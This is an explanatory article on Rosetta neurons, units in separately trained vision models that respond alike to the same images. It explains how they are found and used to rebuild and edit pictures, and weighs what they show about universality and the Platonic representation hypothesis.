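# Rosetta neurons: shared units across vision models as evidence for universality

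## What would it mean for two networks to learn the same unit?

Rosetta neurons are units in separately trained neural networks whose activity rises and falls together when the networks process the same images. Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues coined the term in *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), after searching eight vision models that differ in architecture, purpose and training. They found units in different models that respond to the same things, such as a colour, an outline or an animal's nose, at the same places in an image. The name comes from the Rosetta Stone, on which the same text appears in three scripts, allowing scholars to decipher Egyptian hieroglyphs.

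### Units, activation maps and correlation

A vision network processes a picture in layers. Each layer has many channels, and each channel computes one number at every position of a coarse grid over the picture. A single channel is called a unit, or neuron, and the grid of numbers it produces for a picture is its activation map.

For a picture containing a red hat, unit 131 in layer 0 of the model DINO-ViT produces an activation map that is high over the hat and low elsewhere. Unit 2949 in layer 1 of another model, MAE, produces a similar map. One picture can't show whether the two units respond to hats or to red. Dravid and colleagues settled this by generating more pictures that activate the matched units, and those pictures had the colour red in common.

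Pearson correlation measures such agreement with a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two lists of values rise and fall together, whatever their scale. For units $u$ and $v$ it is

$$r(u,v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,t}\frac{u_{i,t}-\mu_u}{\sigma_u}\cdot\frac{v_{i,t}-\mu_v}{\sigma_v}$$

where $i$ runs over the images, $t$ over the positions in each map, $N$ is the total number of positions, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are each unit's mean and standard deviation. Two units that fire at the same places in the same images score near 1 even if one produces numbers a hundred times larger.

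Five of the eight models are discriminative, meaning they take an image and produce a label or a numerical description. The other three are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a latent code, a list of random numbers, into a picture. The discriminative models also differ in supervision, the answers that people supply during training. One learned from class labels such as "goldfish" or "church", and CLIP learned from images paired with text. DINO and MAE learned without labels. MAE did so by filling in hidden parts of images.

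This variety matters because agreement between near-identical networks can be explained by their being built and trained the same way. If a text-trained network and an image generator agree, the agreement owes less to shared methods and more to the visual world. The test is imperfect, since six of the eight models learned from the same image dataset, ImageNet.

### The universality hypothesis

Interest in shared units comes from a broader conjecture called universality. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Zoom In*, an essay on how to study the insides of neural networks, as one of three claims they called speculative. They stated it as "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A feature, in their usage, is a direction in a layer's activity, meaning a weighted combination of units, and is often a single unit. A circuit is a set of features and the weights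 that connect them.

Olah and colleagues had little evidence for universality and called it anecdotal. Curve detectors and "high-low frequency" detectors had been found in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet, all image classifiers. High-low frequency detectors respond where fine detail on one side meets a smooth area on the other, which helps find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Olah and colleagues also chose not to rely on earlier findings of correlated units, because a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector would correlate strongly and still be different features. They wanted someone to characterise several features in detail, show that those same features form in many models, and then find the same connections between them. Their objection to correlation also applies to Rosetta neurons, which are defined by it.

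Whether networks learn the same units matters for interpretability, the effort to understand what networks compute, because it determines how far findings about one model apply to others. Olah and colleagues compared their programme to cell biology and asked how that science would change if every species had cells with entirely different organelles. Researchers would probably study a few important species and ignore the rest. If universality holds in its strongest sense, interpretability researchers could catalogue features once, in a "periodic table of visual features", and recognise them in each new model. If it mostly fails, they must pick a handful of models that matter to society and hope that these stop changing every year.

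Six years later the evidence is still uneven. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports support for recurring features and circuits across models, but less for the Platonic representation hypothesis, the stronger claim that whole representations converge on a shared form.

### Three claims under one name

"Universality" covers claims of quite different strength, and evidence for a modest one can easily pass as evidence for a bold one.

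The modest claim is that some features recur across networks. A few well-documented cases are enough to establish it, and curve detectors may already be enough. A stronger claim is that most features recur, which requires measuring what fraction of everything a network has learned also appears in other networks. A periodic table of features would depend on something close to this stronger claim. The most demanding claim is that features recur on single units, and not only as directions spread over many units.

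Suppose one network has a unit for "red" and a unit for "round", while a second network has one unit that computes red plus round and another that computes red minus round. Both layers hold the same information, and the second network's next layer can recover "red" by adding the two units. But if red and round vary independently and with equal variance, the first network's red unit has a correlation of at most $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, with any single unit in the second. If a feature is spread evenly over $n$ units, the best correlation falls to $1/\sqrt{n}$. A search that compares units one by one may therefore miss a feature that both networks have learned.

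Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map (plus a constant shift) carries one network's activity onto the other's, and strongly aligned if the individual axes match, up to reordering and rescaling. Their main theorem states when weak alignment forces strong alignment. Many networks pass each unit's value through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and so puts a bend in the unit's response that a linear map cannot remove. So if two networks are weakly aligned both before and after this step, their bends must line up, and every unit whose bend the task uses has a counterpart in the other network. Harder tasks use more units. The exact theorem assumes perfect weak alignment, which real networks almost never show, but Yamins and Nayebi also prove approximate versions.

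In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) took a small image classifier with 92% accuracy, applied a random rotation to a layer, froze that layer and retrained the ones above it. Retraining could not undo the damage. When they rotated layer after layer, the error rose about as much as if those layers had kept random weights. So the units are not an arbitrary choice of axes. But networks that started from different random weights did not settle on the same axes either. Brown and colleagues paired the units of two such networks as closely as possible, and the average match barely changed as they widened the networks up to 32-fold. In all but the narrowest networks, the match was lower after training than between two untrained networks. This is strong evidence against the idea that most features recur on single units, though an average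 over whole layers can hide a well-matched minority.

### When a single unit is a sensible thing to compare

Comparing single units only makes sense if they mean something, and some do. A monosemantic unit responds to one coherent feature, while a polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated ones. Olah and colleagues describe a polysemantic unit in InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. It responds to whiskers and also to shiny bonnets, rather than to some subtle property that cats and cars share.

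The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units, so features have to share units. This is possible because a space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, and features that seldom occur together can share units with little confusion. In the same InceptionV1 network, one layer contains a clean car detector, and the next layer spreads the car feature over units that mainly detect dogs. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models, and that polysemantic units can arise even when there are enough units for each feature to have its own.

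Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) reason in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, the follow-up to the Rosetta work, that a unit dominated by one widely useful feature should reappear in independently trained networks, while a unit that mixes many features can mix them differently each time. If a unit in one network responds to cats and cars, and a unit in another responds to cats and pianos, the two will correlate poorly even though both networks have learned about cats. A search for matching units is therefore likely to favour monosemantic ones, and a failure to match does not show that the feature is missing.

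It also matters whether activations are measured before or after a nonlinearity such as ReLU. These functions act on each unit separately, which gives the individual axes a meaning they would otherwise lack. Researchers call this a privileged basis. In their 2023 search, Dravid and colleagues compared values after the nonlinearity, where they had found the activation maps to be more distinct.

### Matching units before 2023

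*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) was an early attempt to match units systematically. Li and colleagues trained four AlexNet-style classifiers on ImageNet, varying only their random starting weights. The four networks' accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of one another. The researchers then correlated the units of one network with those on the same layer of another and tried three kinds of matching.

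One-to-one matching pairs each unit with a single partner in the other network. Some pairs in the first layer correlated almost perfectly, while for other units the best partner reached only about 0.3. The share of units with no partner correlated above 0.5 was 17% in the first convolutional layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. This may be partly because the two networks have different numbers of units for the same feature. If one network has six face units and the other has five, the sixth has to pair with an unrelated unit.

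For one-to-many matching, Li and colleagues predicted each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network, with a penalty for using many of them. On average, about five units were enough in the first layer and two or three in the second. In the three higher layers the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues could not explain why. Many-to-many matching grouped correlated units from both networks into clusters. One cluster in *Convergent Learning* has four units from one network and three from the other, all responding to green objects.

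Li and colleagues concluded that networks learn some features reliably and others only occasionally. They also found that small groups of units in two networks often span the same subspace even though the individual axes differ, as in the red-and-round example. On this evidence, the modest claim holds, but only some of the individual units in each layer recur across networks, many near the input and few in the middle.

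The percentages depend on the threshold for counting two units as a match. By the arithmetic above, a feature carried by one unit in one network and spread evenly over more than four in the other falls below 0.5. Li and colleagues compared only corresponding layers, so a unit whose counterpart is one layer higher would also count as unmatched. This was the easy case, because the networks shared an architecture, a dataset and a task. Li and colleagues left networks of different designs to future work.

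A second line of research matched single units to concepts labelled by people. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled a collection of images in which human annotators had marked objects, parts, materials and textures, most of them pixel by pixel. For each unit, they kept only the top 0.5% of its activations and enlarged the map to the size of the image. They then scored the remaining region against each labelled concept by dividing the area the two shared by the total area they covered. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if its score passed 0.04, a lenient threshold. They found detectors for concepts as specific as horses and crosswalks.

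Bau and colleagues tested sceptics' claim that any random combination of units would look as meaningful as a single unit. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of one AlexNet layer. The rotated layer carried the same information, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. This is good evidence that individual units are special, at least relative to concepts that people have names for.

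*Network Dissection* covered many architectures and both supervised and self-supervised training, but it examined one network at a time, so it does not establish whether different networks learn the same units. When Bau and colleagues retrained the same network from new random weights, they got similar numbers of detectors, but similar counts do not show whether any particular unit had returned. Two networks can each have a "dog" unit by the 0.04 threshold and still respond to different parts of the dog. The method also cannot identify concepts missing from its list of labels. This limited it most in the early layers, where the list had too few colours and textures to describe most of the units that people could interpret.

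Neither study had matched individual units across networks, including image generators, with different architectures and training goals. Dravid and colleagues compared units in one network with units in another instead of with annotators' labels, and kept a pair only if each unit ranked among the other's closest matches.

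## How are Rosetta neurons found, and what did the search turn up?

Units in different networks sit at different depths, produce activation maps of different sizes and have values on different scales, so a search for matches must first remove these differences. Dravid and colleagues did this for one pair of models at a time, an image generator, G, and a discriminative model, D, and then combined the results across models.

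### From generated pictures to matched pairs

The researchers use G to generate 1,600 pictures, each from a random latent code, and record the activation map of every unit in G. They then run the same pictures through D and record its maps. The pictures have to come from G because a GAN cannot take a photograph as input, while D can process any picture.

If a unit in G has a 7-by-7 map and a unit in D has a 14-by-14 map, the researchers enlarge the smaller map by bilinear interpolation, which fills each new position with a weighted average of the nearest original values. The two units then have values at the same 196 positions in each of 1,600 pictures, or 313,600 positions in total. The researchers use these values to compute the Pearson correlation $r(u,v)$ between every unit in G and every unit in D, regardless of layer.

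Next comes the filter. For a unit $u$ in G, let $\mathrm{NN}_K(u;D)$ be the $K$ units in D that correlate with it most highly, and define $\mathrm{NN}_K(v;G)$ in the same way for a unit $v$ in D. A pair survives if each unit is on the other's list:

$$BB(G,D;K)=\{(u,v): v\in \mathrm{NN}_K(u;D)\ \text{and}\ u\in \mathrm{NN}_K(v;G)\}$$

BB stands for "best buddies", a name for mutual nearest neighbours that Dravid and colleagues borrowed from earlier work on image matching. They set $K=5$. "Nearest" has to mean most highly correlated, because their formula would select the least similar units if read literally. They call the correlation a "distance" and define the neighbours as the units with the smallest distances.

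The two-way requirement removes units that correlate weakly with almost everything. For example, a unit in D that responds to whatever is in the middle of a picture may be among the five best matches for dozens of units in G, but at most five of those units can be among its own five best matches.

An invented example with three units on each side shows what the filter does and doesn't guarantee.

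| | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| G2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| G3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 |

With $K=1$, only G1–D1 survives. G2 also correlates best with D1, but D1's best match is G1, so the filter drops G2–D1 despite its correlation of 0.7. With $K=2$, five pairs survive: G1–D1, G1–D2, G2–D1, G2–D2 and G3–D3. G3–D3 survives with a correlation of just 0.15 because none of D3's correlations exceeds 0.2. G3–D2 has a higher correlation, 0.2, but fails because D2 correlates more strongly with two other units. The rule ranks matches but sets no minimum correlation, so a surviving pair may be a strong match or only the best of several weak ones.

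Dravid and colleagues justify the filter with a result from *Best-Buddies Similarity* (Oron, Dekel and colleagues, 2016), which used mutual nearest neighbours to find a small image patch inside a larger picture. Oron, Dekel and colleagues showed, for points on a line, that points from two sets are most likely to be mutual nearest neighbours when both sets come from the same distribution. But they counted many pairs to get one score for a whole patch, and they noted that individual pairs may not match in meaning. The Rosetta search relies on each pair, so the earlier result supports the filter only loosely.

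### Joining five models and merging duplicates

The researchers repeat the matching between the same generator and each of the five discriminative models. A Rosetta neuron across all of them is one unit in G together with a partner in every D:

$$R=\{(u,v_1,\dots,v_5): (u,v_i)\in BB(G,D_i;K)\ \text{for every } i\}$$

A generator unit is kept only if it has a partner in all five models. It can have up to five partners in each model, and so can appear in as many as $5^5=3{,}125$ combinations. Several generator units may also respond to the same thing, such as edges or faces. Dravid and colleagues therefore match the generator's units against each other and put two Rosetta neurons in the same cluster if their generator units are mutual nearest neighbours. Each cluster counts as one concept, and they call the list of clusters a dictionary.

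The search covered these networks, with StyleGAN2 appearing in two versions:

| Model | Type | What it learned from |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL | generator | ImageNet |
| BigGAN | generator | ImageNet |
| StyleGAN2 | generator | LSUN cats |
| StyleGAN2 | generator | LSUN horses |
| ResNet50 | discriminative, class labels | ImageNet |
| DINO-ResNet50 | discriminative, no labels | ImageNet |
| DINO-ViT | discriminative, no labels | ImageNet |
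| MAE | discriminative, no labels | ImageNet |
| CLIP-ResNet50 | discriminative, paired text | WebImageText |

LSUN is a collection of photographs sorted by category, and WebImageText consists of images from the web with accompanying text.

### About fifty concepts

A typical dictionary has around 50 concepts. For tench, a fish that ImageNet photos often show in an angler's hands, the concepts include the fish and the person's head, hand and shirt. They also include contour, shading and skin tone, which are not objects. Unlike *Network Dissection*, the search needs no list of labels, but someone has to look at the maps afterwards and decide what each concept is.

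The positions of the matched units fit the way each network processes images. A generator works from a coarse layout towards pixels, while a discriminative model works from pixels towards more abstract features. In the examples that Dravid and colleagues list by number, the units for red are near the pixels in all three networks, in layer 9 of StyleGAN2, layer 0 of DINO-ViT and layer 1 of MAE. The units for the other three concepts are further from the pixels, in layers 5 and 6 of StyleGAN2, layers 6 to 10 of DINO-ViT and layers 7 to 11 of MAE. Four hand-picked examples cannot establish a rule, but a search confined to corresponding layers would have missed these matches.

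Some matches are less exact than their labels suggest. One concept in the dictionary for the briard, a shaggy breed of dog, looks like "tongue". In one picture the dog's tongue is out of sight, yet the matched units in StyleGAN-XL and DINO-ResNet50 both fire where it would normally be. Dravid and colleagues give this as an example of the spurious correlations that their method can pick up. The two units agree here, but the label is wrong. Both may respond to the area below a dog's nose, which usually contains a tongue in these pictures. It is also possible that one responds to that area and the other to nearby fur, and that 1,600 pictures of similar dogs can't separate the two. Olah and colleagues raised the same problem with their fur-texture and dog-body detectors.

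The ImageNet dictionaries make that problem worse because each covers a single class, such as briard, church, goldfish or espresso. A match in one of these dictionaries is evidence that two units agree on images of that class, but units that agree on briards may disagree on churches.

### Rebuilding and editing pictures

Because every match includes a generator unit, the researchers could use the matches to make pictures. They start from GAN inversion, the search for a latent code from which a fixed generator will reproduce a given image. Ordinary inversion compares the generated picture with the target. Dravid and colleagues instead run the target image $I$ through D, record the maps of its Rosetta neurons, and adjust the latent code $z$ until the partner units in G produce similar maps. They minimise

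$$-L_{act}(z,I)+\alpha L_{reg}(z)$$

where $L_{reg}$ penalises large latent codes, $\alpha$ sets the weight of that penalty, and $L_{act}$ is the average agreement over matched pairs:

$$L_{act}(z,I)=\frac{1}{|BB|}\sum_{(u,v)\in BB}\sum_t \frac{u_t(z)-\mu_u}{\sigma_u}\cdot\frac{v_t(I)-\mu_v}{\sigma_v}$$

The sum runs over positions $t$ in one picture, but the means and standard deviations come from all the pictures used in the search, so the optimisation can both move and remove features. If both pictures contain a nose, but in different places, the optimisation moves the generated nose to match the target. If the target has no nose, the nose unit in D is below its usual activation everywhere, and the optimisation lowers the partner unit's activation in G until the nose disappears.

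The objective doesn't compare pixels, so the target can be a kind of picture the generator never learned to make. Given a photograph of a dog, a StyleGAN2 trained only on cats produces a cat in the same pose. Sketches and cartoons also work as targets. These results are good evidence that the matches carry information about layout and parts from one network to another, at least when the researchers use many of them together.

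Dravid and colleagues added the matches to a standard inversion of StyleGAN-XL for ordinary photographs and measured the improvement on 5,000 ImageNet images, five from each class. The baseline used only a perceptual loss, which compares two images by the features a deep network extracts from them.

| Guidance | PSNR (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
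| Perceptual loss only | 13.99 | 0.340 | 0.48 |
| + DINO-ResNet50 matches | 15.06 | 0.360 | 0.45 |
| + CLIP matches | 15.20 | 0.362 | 0.44 |
| + matches from all five models | 15.42 | 0.365 | 0.46 |

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures pixel error on a logarithmic scale, and SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) criticises both as simple, shallow functions that miss much of human perception. It introduces LPIPS, which compares deep-network features and adjusts the comparison to fit human judgements of similarity.

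The rise in PSNR from 13.99 to 15.42 corresponds to a mean squared pixel error roughly 28% lower. Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger (2022), in *StyleGAN-XL*, reported 13.5 for inversions with their own model and 10.8 with BigGAN, at a higher resolution. The matches help noticeably, though the reconstructions remain rough. LPIPS improves less, from 0.48 to 0.46 with all matches, and CLIP matches alone do better, at 0.44. Dravid and colleagues suggest that the matches constrain the layout early in the generator and keep the search from settling on a poor solution. They did not compare the gain with guidance from other features of the same discriminative models, so it is unclear how much of it depends on matching single units.

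Editing works the same way. The researchers take a generated picture, change the maps of its Rosetta neurons by hand, and search for a latent code that produces the changed maps. To zoom in, they double the size of each map and keep the centre. To move an object, they shift the maps, and to duplicate it, they join the left half of a left-shifted map to the right half of a right-shifted one. Setting the maps of one or two units to the lowest value emptied a glass of beer and removed the food from a plate. Raising the values of chosen units added crema to an espresso and a tongue to a dog. Each edit takes under five minutes on one A100 graphics processor and needs no retraining.

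These edits are striking, but they test only the generator. Once the search has matched the units, the researchers edit a picture by changing maps in G, and D plays no part. They never switch off the matched unit in D to see whether D then fails to recognise a beer or a tongue. The edits would look the same even if a unit in a classifier tracked tongues perfectly but the later layers didn't use its output.

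Even for the generator, the evidence is indirect. Dravid and colleagues found that overwriting units directly left visible flaws in images from large, diverse GANs, so they search for a new latent code instead. Because a new latent code changes every unit in G at once, the edits show only that a unit's map and an object appear and disappear together, not that the unit produces the object.

### Is it the visual world, or ImageNet?

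Dravid and colleagues conclude that certain visual concepts are "inherently embedded in the natural world" and that different models can learn them regardless of task or architecture. But most of the models learned from the same images, in ImageNet, which could instead explain the shared units. If ImageNet has many photographs of anglers holding fish, networks trained on it may share a "hand under fish" unit for that reason alone.

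Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of shared data directly in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*. They trained pairs of small networks on datasets with a controlled share of examples in common. In nearly all their settings, including image classifiers, an image generator and small language models, networks with more data in common had more similar representations. Overlap in task had the same effect, and combining the two had the strongest effect. They compared whole layers, though, so the size of the effect on single units is unknown.

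Evidence from existing models suggests the opposite. For each of 162 vision models, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, 2026) broke down the pattern of similarities among 22,248 object images into 50 dimensions. Some dimensions recurred across many models, and differences in training data, architecture or objective did not explain which ones. But this result can't settle the question for Rosetta neurons, because the study compared dimensions of image similarity rather than individual neurons. Mahner and colleagues chose this approach partly because individual neurons have no standard counterpart from one model to the next.

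StyleGAN-XL poses a further problem because it learned from other networks as well as from pictures. Sauer and colleagues trained it against discriminators, networks that classify pictures as real or generated, using features from two pretrained ImageNet classifiers as the discriminators' input. They also initialised its class representations from one of these classifiers and penalised it when a third classifier failed to recognise the intended class in a generated picture. A match between StyleGAN-XL and ResNet50 may therefore come from what the generator learned from classifiers. This also weakens the claim that the shared concepts appear without labels, at least for the dictionaries built on StyleGAN-XL.

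The best evidence against the ImageNet explanation comes from StyleGAN2 and CLIP. StyleGAN2 predates this training method and learned from LSUN, while CLIP learned from WebImageText. The cat and horse dictionaries include units from both models, so a common dataset is unlikely to have caused those matches. The matches could still reflect similarities between the datasets, since all of them consist largely of photographs that people chose to take and put online, often with the subject in the middle. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that how to separate shared training data from shared structure in the world remains an open question for large models.

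### How many matches, and how many by chance?

Dravid and colleagues report neither the share of units that matched nor a null control. Without the share, it is hard to judge whether 50 concepts is a lot. MAE has 12 layers with 3,072 units each, or about 37,000 in all, so even if every concept covered ten of them, the dictionary would include less than 1.5% of MAE's units. Pairs of models may share more, since a unit has to match in all five models to enter a dictionary. The result supports the claim that some features recur on single units, but not that most do.

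A null control matters because the filter always keeps at least one pair, even if the two networks have nothing in common. The highest correlation in any table is the highest in both its row and its column. In a table of 1,000 by 1,000 independent random numbers, each entry has a 1 in 1,999 chance of meeting that condition, so about 500 mutual pairs would be expected by chance at $K=1$. Real correlations are not independent, and the controls that Dravid and colleagues added in 2026 left far fewer matches than this calculation would suggest. Without those controls in 2023, readers had to judge the matches by how the maps looked and how well the edits worked.

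### The generator as a hub

The method never compares two GANs directly, because there is no simple way to make both generate the same picture. It failed on diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise in many steps. Dravid and colleagues suspected that the noisy picture entering each step determines the outcome more than any single unit does. They later got the matching to work with one-step diffusion models.

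The discriminative models could all have processed the same pictures, but the 2023 search did not compare them with one another either. Every match runs through the generator, which acts as a hub. If a unit in DINO and a unit in CLIP both match the same unit in StyleGAN2, the dictionary lists all three as one concept. Correlation does not carry over so easily. *When is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proves that if two variables have correlations $a$ and $b$ with a third, their correlation with each other is at least

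$$ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

This is because each variable has a part that follows the third variable and a remainder that does not, and the two remainders may be exact opposites. When $a=b$, the bound simplifies to $2a^2-1$. Two units that each correlate 0.7 with the hub can therefore be almost uncorrelated with each other (−0.02). If each correlates 0.9 with the hub, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.62.

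The worst case is unlikely. If the remainders are unrelated, the expected correlation is $ab$, or 0.49 for two units at 0.7 and 0.81 for two at 0.9. But at 0.49, each unit would account for only about a quarter of the variance in the other. A dictionary entry could be one feature found in six networks, or a generator feature with five units loosely correlated with it. Which one it is depends on how high the correlations are, and Dravid and colleagues do not report them for the matched sets. Correlating the five discriminative units with one another on the same 1,600 pictures would have answered the question directly.

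## Do the matches show that networks converge on the same representation?

A year after the Rosetta search, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used its result as evidence for a much larger claim. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they proposed that networks with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Pictures and captions correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks trained on either one learn to represent the same underlying world.

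Huh and colleagues expect networks to converge partly because each task rules out some representations, so fewer will work for a network that performs many tasks. Larger networks can also compute more functions, so two of them are more likely to both reach the best one.

### Measuring alignment by neighbours

A layer turns each picture into a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with one axis per unit. To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues find each picture's $k$ nearest neighbours in both spaces and compute the share that the two lists have in common:

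$$\text{alignment}=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of pictures and $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of $k$ pictures closest to picture $i$ in network A. If the two networks share 4 of every 10 neighbours, the score is 0.4. Huh and colleagues call this a mutual nearest-neighbour metric. The neighbours here are pictures with similar representations, whereas in the 2023 search they were units with correlated activity.

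The measure can also compare models that take different kinds of input. Huh and colleagues gave Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models, then checked whether images that were neighbours in a vision model had captions that were neighbours in a language model. Better language models agreed more with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks in a standard benchmark agreed more with one another.

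The agreement between vision and language is above chance but low. With 1,024 image–caption pairs and $k=10$, chance gives a score of about 0.01. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) measured 0.154 between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model Qwen2.5-72B. That is about sixteen times chance, but the two models share only one or two of a picture's ten neighbours.

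Huh and colleagues cite Rosetta neurons as a "common dictionary independently discovered by all models", but the 2023 experiment supports a weaker claim. Its dictionaries contain only the units that matched across all six models in a search, which may be a small share of the total. "Independently" is also too strong for networks that mostly learned from ImageNet.

### What a rotation changes

A more basic difficulty is that neighbour lists and matched units measure different properties. Take a network and make a copy in which a rotation $Q$ has turned the axes of one layer. For any two pictures with representations $x$ and $y$,

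$$\lVert Qx-Qy\rVert=\lVert x-y\rVert$$

so every picture keeps its neighbours, and the copy has an alignment of exactly 1 with the original. The units, however, have changed. By the same arithmetic as in the red-and-round example, a feature that the rotation spreads evenly over 100 units may correlate only 0.1 with each of them. Two networks can therefore be perfectly aligned in the Platonic sense without having a single convincing Rosetta neuron in common.

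Two networks can also share some units while their representations differ overall. Suppose two layers, one from each network, have 1,000 units each, all independent and equally variable within a layer. If 50 units are identical in both layers and the other 950 are unrelated, those 50 would be perfect Rosetta neurons. But they would contribute only 5% of the squared distance between two pictures, on average, and the squared distances in one network would correlate at 0.05 with those in the other. The neighbour lists would overlap little more than expected by chance. Shared units in real networks might vary more than the rest and so contribute more to these distances, but we can't tell that from a few dozen matches.

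So the Platonic representation hypothesis does not imply that Rosetta neurons exist, and finding them gives it little support. They bear on whether networks share the axes themselves, which the neighbour measure cannot detect.

### Are single units special?

If the axes are arbitrary, rotating one network's representation should not change how well its units match those of another network. Khosla and Williams (2023) tested this in *Soft Matching Distance*, but first they needed a fair way to score layers of different sizes.

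Pairing every unit with its best partner favours wide layers. In an example from Khosla and Williams, networks X and Y have three units each and nothing in common, while network Z has six units that include a match for all of them. Best-partner scoring makes Z a perfect match for X and also for Y, which wrongly suggests that X resembles Y. Their alternative lets each unit split a fixed amount of weight among several partners:

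$$s(X,Y)=\max_P\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,r(x_i,y_j)$$

$P_{ij}$ is the weight on the pair of units $x_i$ and $y_j$, and $r$ is their correlation. The weights for each unit in X must add up to $1/N_X$, and those for each unit in Y to $1/N_Y$, where $N_X$ and $N_Y$ are the numbers of units in X and Y. Half of Z's units now have no good partner in X, so the score for X and Z drops to 0.5.

Khosla and Williams then rotated one network of a pair in small steps, from its original axes to random ones. The score was highest at the original axes and fell steadily as the rotation increased. They got this result in early and late layers, for networks with different starting weights, architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16) and datasets (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). In these small image classifiers, units match better than arbitrary directions would.

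Khosla and Williams's result is compatible with the more negative finding of Brown and colleagues, from the same year, that separately trained networks do not learn the same axes. Khosla and Williams compared trained networks with rotated versions of themselves, while Brown and colleagues compared them with untrained networks and with a perfect one-to-one match. Units can match better than they would after a random rotation and still be far from matching one to one.

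Brown and colleagues also copied the first two blocks of layers from one network into another, froze them, and trained the remaining layers from new random weights. The units in the two networks then matched much more closely. This suggests that some of the mismatch comes from chance differences in the early layers, which later layers build on.

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) studied brains as well as artificial networks in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. The full study appeared in 2026. According to de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, the study found that the original axes of vision networks, hearing networks and sensory cortex agree across systems better than rotated axes do.

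The effect is much smaller in language models. De Varda and colleagues gave 627 sentences to 12 models with up to 3 billion parameters. They used some of the sentences to match each unit in one model to its most correlated unit in another, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. With Pythia-160M as the reference model, the average correlation was 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The correlation was slightly higher on the original axes in all 12 comparisons. Even between two copies of Pythia-160M that differed only in their random seed, it was just 0.30. When they searched for the rotation that gave the best match, it produced a much higher correlation than the original axes, so they call the axes "partially canonical".

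The average correlation after rotation is 0.25, and rotated axes have no special status, so most of the average correlation here comes from the two models' similar geometry rather than from their learning the same units. In any search for shared units, a high correlation between two units is informative only to the extent that it exceeds what rotated axes would give, and the 2023 search had no such baseline. However, all these scores are averages over whole layers, so a small group of well-matched units would barely change them.

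De Varda and colleagues studied the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to. They did not test the neurons inside the layers, where the nonlinearity gives a stronger reason to expect meaningful axes. The advantage of the original axes was close to zero before training and grew during it, so it came mostly from training.

Yamins and Nayebi offer a reason why separately trained networks should share axes. Their theorem about weak and strong alignment includes a lower bound on the fraction of units with an exact counterpart. If two networks are weakly aligned before and after the nonlinearity, that fraction is at least $m/d$, where $m$ is the smallest number of units whose nonlinearity a layer must use to solve the task to a given accuracy, and $d$ is the number of units in the layer. For example, if the task needs the nonlinearity of 300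 units in a layer of 1,000, at least 30% of the units in such networks match.

Widening a layer raises $d$ without making the task harder, which weakens the guarantee. This fits Brown and colleagues' finding that wider networks match no better. But the theory does not explain the result for language models, because the residual stream has no nonlinearity acting on each unit. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the cause may be Adam, a common training algorithm that scales each weight's update separately.

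### What 162 vision models share

Counting matched units is not the only way to find out what networks have in common. Mahner and colleagues, in the study of 162 vision models described earlier, started from the similarities between pictures. For each model they approximated the table of similarities $S$ by

$$S\approx WW^{\top}$$

where $W$ has a row for each picture, 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a dimension that gives every picture a weight. One dimension might give high weights to food, another to red things. Mahner and colleagues paired the columns of every two models one to one. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its partners in the other 161 models, after a correction for the agreement that remains when someone shuffles the pictures.

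Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Separate runs of the analysis on the same model do not agree perfectly, which limits how high a score can be, and 0.54 is about 64% of that limit. Most models had some widely shared dimensions and some that were nearly unique to them.

People found the shared dimensions easier to interpret. Mahner and colleagues showed raters the 64 pictures with the highest weights on a dimension and asked what they had in common. Raters found no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions but in only 4% of the most universal ones. About 80% of the most universal dimensions grouped pictures by object or concept, sometimes along with appearance. The Rosetta dictionaries, by contrast, include plenty of colours, contours and shading. This is probably partly because Mahner and colleagues mainly used the layer just before the output, while the 2023 search covered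 all layers.

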